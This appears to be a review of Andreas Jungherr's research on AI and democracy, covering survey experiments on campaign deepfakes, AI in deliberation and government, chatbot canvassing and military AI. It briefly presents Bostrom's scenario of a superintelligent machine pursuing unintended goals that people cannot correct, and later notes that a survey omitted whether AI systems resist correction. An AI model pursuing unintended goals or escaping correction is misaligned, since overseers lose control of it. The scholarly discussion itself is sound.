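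Jungherr cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of work that treats AI as a threat to human life. Bostrom asks what would happen if a machine became far more capable than people and pursued goals they had not intended. People might be unable to correct it afterwards, so they would have to work out how to control it in advance. In this view, Jungherr's four areas are secondary, because citizens who cannot control such a system have lost self-rule whatever happens to the news market.

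Jungherr warned that interested parties could use talk of AGI and extinction as a "smokescreen" to distract regulators from everyday questions of governance. Some companies may do this, but their warnings could still be correct. The two concerns also compete less than he implies, because the external audits he wants for platforms would need much the same access to companies and their systems as inspections for dangerous capabilities.

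It is unclear whether Jungherr has revised his view of AGI. In July 2025, he praised an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay on generative AI and elections as a corrective to "AI-panic merchants", but this comment was about elections and did not revise his earlier claim about AGI.

### Alarm, regulation and dependence

His public comments on AI have been sceptical from the start. He told ZVKI that when ChatGPT appeared, he expected it to get a week or two of attention. He thought the attention lasted partly because anyone could try the system and partly because OpenAI and Microsoft kept making announcements. Technology companies, he said, benefit when people credit their products with incredible abilities, and journalists find it easier to describe a model as if it were human than to explain how it works. He even objected to saying that a model "understands" or "hallucinates". He also thought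 that a wave of disillusionment would probably follow, a prediction that now looks wrong.

When he joined the board of bidt, he said he wanted to explain the influence of digital technology "beyond alarmism and digital rapture". He has criticised alarm more often than rapture, perhaps because he thinks it dominates in Germany. In bidt's portrait of him, he says that Germans discuss digital media, the digital economy and AI very negatively and lose sight of the risks of rejecting them. He argues that Germany now has a problem with AI because data-based businesses never became large there. He would like to study why societies exaggerate some risks and ignore others, such as the loss of prosperity.

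When announcing an interview with the German political science site Portal für Politikwissenschaft in March 2025, Jungherr also wrote that digital dependence on the United States and China was partly a result of Germany's own appetite for regulation. Germany has had strict data protection law since the 1970s, which may well have discouraged some businesses, but American companies also had more venture capital and a much larger home market. Showing that regulation made a substantial difference would require a comparison with countries that had similar markets and looser rules.

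This complaint is in some tension with the 2023 framework, in which Jungherr asked for audits, transparency and effective government oversight of AI companies. The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules that stop firms from using data or publishing content, but supports rules that let outsiders check what firms do. Even so, a large American company can afford audits more easily than a new German competitor, so the oversight he wants could add to the dependence he criticises.

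## Survey research on public attitudes to AI, 2024 to 2026

In his 2023 framework, Jungherr described how AI might affect democracy but had little evidence of what citizens think about it. He has been collecting that evidence since 2024, mostly with preregistered survey experiments. Adrian Rauchfleisch, who works on politics, technology and journalism in Asia, Europe and the United States, co-authored all these studies. He and Jungherr had tested disinformation warnings together in 2022. Alexander Wuttke, an assistant professor at LMU Munich who studies how ordinary citizens see liberal democracy, joined them for the research on campaigns and government.

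### Deception in American campaigns

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) examined 3,333 news articles on AI in American elections. About 64% dealt with deception, and only 9% discussed how AI might help campaigns run their operations or reach voters. In 2024, the researchers ran three studies with 7,635 American respondents in total to find out whether the public sees a difference between these uses, and whether deceiving people with AI hurts the party that does it.

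In the first, from 4 to 7 April, 1,199 people each rated nine of 15 campaign tasks. Between 64% and 70% said that deceptive tasks, such as deepfakes and fake grassroots support from bots, violated campaign norms. The figures were 55% to 59% for outreach, such as testing messages, and 48% to 64% for operations, such as drafting texts. People objected most to deception, but deciding where to spend resources was the only task that fewer than half considered a violation, and 53% objected even to transcription. Using software to transcribe a recording breaks no obvious campaign norm, so the answers probably also reflect a general dislike of AI. Participants did not rate the same tasks done by people, which would have helped to separate that dislike from objections to the tasks themselves.

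The second study, from 19 to 21 June, was an experiment with 1,985 people. About 500 read examples of AI deception, a similar number read about operations, another similar group read about outreach, and a control group read nothing. Among those who read about deception, 38% supported a complete stop to the development and use of AI, compared with 29% of the control group. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from about 3 to 15 points. Reading about deception did not significantly change how people rated the parties or the fairness of elections.

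For the third study, from 25 to 30 June, the team recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents and attributed the deception to candidates of one party or the other. Democrats and Republicans recognised that their own party had violated a norm but did not rate the party any lower. Independents did not rate either party lower. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore, ruled out substantial shifts in every group.

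This is good evidence that a short report of AI deception does not damage an American party. It is weaker evidence about candidates, because respondents rated parties. A named politician caught using a deepfake could still lose support, especially in a primary, where voters can punish the politician without helping the other party. Jungherr and colleagues also note that their texts were brief, that repeated violations might gradually erode trust in elections, and that voters in less polarised countries may react differently.

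They conclude that incentives are misaligned, since a party can deceive voters with little harm to itself while support grows for restricting AI as a whole. They worry that sweeping bans would slow harmless uses without reducing the risk much. The 2024 preprint took its title, *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban*, from the ban result. But 29% of the control group, who had read nothing about deception, also favoured a stop, perhaps for other reasons such as jobs or safety. Whether the nine-point increase is harmful depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, which a campaign experiment cannot settle.

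*Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025) compares the views of 1,199 Americans, surveyed in April 2024, with those of 1,200 Taiwanese, surveyed from 26 to 29 January that year, shortly after Taiwan's presidential election. The American data seem to come from the same survey as the first campaign study, as the panel, sample size and reliability figures all match, so they are not independent confirmation of it. Average support for regulation was 5.09 out of 7 in the United States and 4.60 in Taiwan. In both countries, people who saw greater risks in AI wanted more regulation. Those who saw greater benefits wanted less regulation in the United States but more in Taiwan.

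### The AI penalty in deliberation and government

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have to recruit members, summarise what people say, check facts and keep discussions civil. AI could make this feasible for much larger groups. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested whether people would still want to take part if AI did this work. From 11 to 18 February 2025, they showed 1,850 Germans six of 12 such tasks, three performed by AI and three by humans, with random assignment. After each task, respondents said how interested they would be in joining and rated the quality of the process, including its fairness and whether people like them would be heard.

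When AI performed the task, willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower and the quality rating 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty. The estimates are precise, but the penalty is modest compared with the standard deviation of the willingness answers, which was almost two points. People were especially reluctant to let AI summarise and organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising contribution. They rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought AI was less suited to that job.

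The penalty varied with people's general view of AI. The estimated drop in willingness was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation above the average in perceived AI risk, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below it. People who saw large benefits in AI, or who thought it could develop humour or morals, also showed little or no penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore warn of a new "deliberative divide", in which people who distrust AI stay away from discussions that it helps to run and their views go unheard.

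They say this divide does not follow older ones such as education. That conclusion is premature, because they also say they do not know how attitudes to AI are distributed across society. If people with less education turn out to be more suspicious of AI, the new divide would deepen the old one. Education and income did not predict willingness to take part in this survey's hypothetical scenario, but, as they note, accepting a hypothetical invitation takes no time or money.

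Experience could also shrink the penalty. In research by Tessler and colleagues (2024), which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite as conflicting evidence, people were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation, whereas the German respondents had only read a description. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people who receive an invitation will not have tried AI facilitation either, which is a fair defence of the result as a measure of recruitment. But the design may have enlarged the penalty, because every respondent saw both AI and human facilitators, which draws attention to a difference that a real invitation would not mention.

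In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (May 2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a more mixed reaction to AI in public administration. They draw on principal-agent theory, which deals with how someone who delegates a task can keep control over whoever does it. In Britain, 1,198 people read three short descriptions, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some versions described officials doing the work as they do now, and others described AI doing it more efficiently. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph about a risk, such as growing dependence on AI, decisions that are hard to challenge, or reasoning that nobody can inspect.

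Reading about efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. When the text mentioned a risk, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until citizens notice what they have given up.

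The experiment does not show that AI itself caused the large drop. The risk texts described a system with serious faults, while the human version described ordinary officials without any. A text about human officials whose decisions nobody could understand or appeal might have done similar damage. The rise in trust may not be due to AI either, since people may just like faster service. The smaller result is more convincing, because people felt less in control even when they had read only good things about the AI.

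### Chatbots as canvassers

Many experiments have shown that a conversation with AI can change people's minds. Costello and colleagues (2024) used AI dialogues to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and Lin and colleagues (2025) used them to persuade voters. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) accept these findings but object that the experimenters required participants to read the message or talk to the chatbot. Outside a study, voters can close the chat, and they may think worse of whoever sent the chatbot.

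To measure that reaction, they surveyed 1,800 people in Britain from 9 to 20 February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States from 6 to 14 March. Respondents named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The 2×2 design varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking. About 450 people in each country read each of the four versions.

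The first four columns of numbers show average differences in points on a seven-point scale, and "ns" marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interaction is how much the effect of persuasion changes when a chatbot replaces the human.

| Outcome | Persuading, US | Persuading, UK | AI, US | AI, UK | Interaction, US | Interaction, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 ns | −0.23 | +0.02 ns | −0.03 ns | +0.25 ns | +0.40 |
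| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 | −0.17 ns | −0.25 ns |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 | +0.20 ns | +0.21 ns |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 | +0.08 ns | +0.39 |
| Avoiding future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 | −0.27 ns | −0.35 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 | −0.13 ns | −0.30 |

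People disliked being persuaded, and they separately disliked talking to a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the first dislike to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to hold an opinion. They think the second comes from a sense that machines are inappropriate canvassers. The results fit that distinction. Persuasion had a much larger effect than AI on perceived threat, but AI lowered acceptability at least as much as persuasion did in the United States and nearly as much in Britain.

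The two penalties did not reinforce each other as they had predicted, so people did not judge a persuasive chatbot more harshly than the two penalties added together would imply. In Britain, four of the six interactions were significant in the opposite direction. For perceived positive impact, for example, the AI penalty there was about half a point when the campaign wanted to inform and about a tenth of a point when it wanted to persuade. A civic group that offers neutral information may therefore lose more by using a chatbot than a campaign that people already dislike.

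The gaps between the British and American results are small enough to be chance, and all 12 interactions point towards weaker combined effects. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the results differ because British campaigns are shorter and more tightly regulated, which makes persuasion feel less normal, but it is too early to look for an explanation.

Their point about enforced exposure is sound, but the results support only part of it. If voters refused to talk to chatbots, willingness to take part should have been lower for AI, but it was not lower in either country. The confidence intervals also exclude a drop as large as the 0.30 points in the German deliberation study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that few people want to talk to an opposing campaign in any case, so willingness could not fall much. This is only partly convincing, because average willingness was 3.58 and 3.80 on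 a scale that starts at 1, and persuasive intent did lower it in Britain. People did say they would avoid future campaign contact, so the negative effect may come later.

The lower opinion of the organisation also seems to contradict the 2024 finding that parties lose nothing even when they deceive people. The results probably differ because respondents in 2026 were judging an unnamed campaign, to which they had no loyalty and about which they knew little else. Most Americans, by contrast, have settled views of the Democrats and Republicans, so the AI penalty for a well-known party could be much smaller than the one in the table. A campaign that wins votes through chatbots might also accept some loss of goodwill. To find out whether the votes gained outweigh that loss, researchers would have to give voters a real chatbot they were free to ignore, then measure both their votes and their opinion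 of the sender.

### What people expect from AI systems

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked what people want from AI outside election campaigns. AI alignment usually means making AI systems act as intended, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch extend the term to what the public expects of AI outputs. They surveyed 1,756 Americans from 1 to 6 March 2024 and 1,800 Germans from 14 to 18 March. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important four criteria were when choosing an AI service.

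| Criterion | United States, mean | Germany, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive social values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans and Germans both ranked accuracy and safety highest, although Germans put safety slightly ahead. Americans gave higher ratings to the first three criteria. The difference on aspirational portrayals disappears once the analysis accounts for other characteristics such as age, politics and use of AI. Strong supporters of free speech were more favourable to measures on accuracy, safety and bias, whereas in earlier research they tended to oppose moderating social media posts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard machine output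 as speech that deserves the same protection.

They attribute the gap between the countries to Americans' greater involvement with AI. Only 11% of the Americans said they never used it, compared with 27% of the Germans. But the Americans came from Prolific's survey panel and the Germans from Bilendi's, so some of the gap may reflect who joins each panel.

A single question about choosing a service is a weak measure of alignment. It shows what people look for in a product, and almost anyone will say that accuracy matters when they don't have to give up anything for it. Respondents did not have to choose in the difficult cases, where goals conflict, for example when an accurate answer would help someone build a weapon, or when correcting a bias makes a picture less true to the data. The safety item covers only harmful content. It leaves out whether a system pursues goals its developers did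 not intend or lets people correct it, which matters more as AI systems begin to act on their own. The survey is better evidence about how people want companies to moderate AI outputs, and the two authors themselves use the word "moderation" for most of their analysis.

For their newest study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Antonia Schlude (bidt) and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89 out of 7.

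Support for military AI depended most on whether people thought AI benefits society. Each additional point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for a more favourable view of military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to support across the six uses combined, though it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous use in a later analysis that the team had not preregistered. The team concludes that everyday experience of AI matters more than fear of killer robots. Their questions do not quite show this, since the items on benefits cover economic growth, government planning, party communication and threats to humanity, but not everyday use.

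Two results contradicted their predictions. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, and so were people with more confidence in the international order. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, and so want their own army to have it. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings whatever the question, which would make both associations look more positive and could hide some of the effect of moral opposition. The scale for views on military force includes a reverse-worded statement to guard against this, but the scales for AI risks and moral opposition do not.
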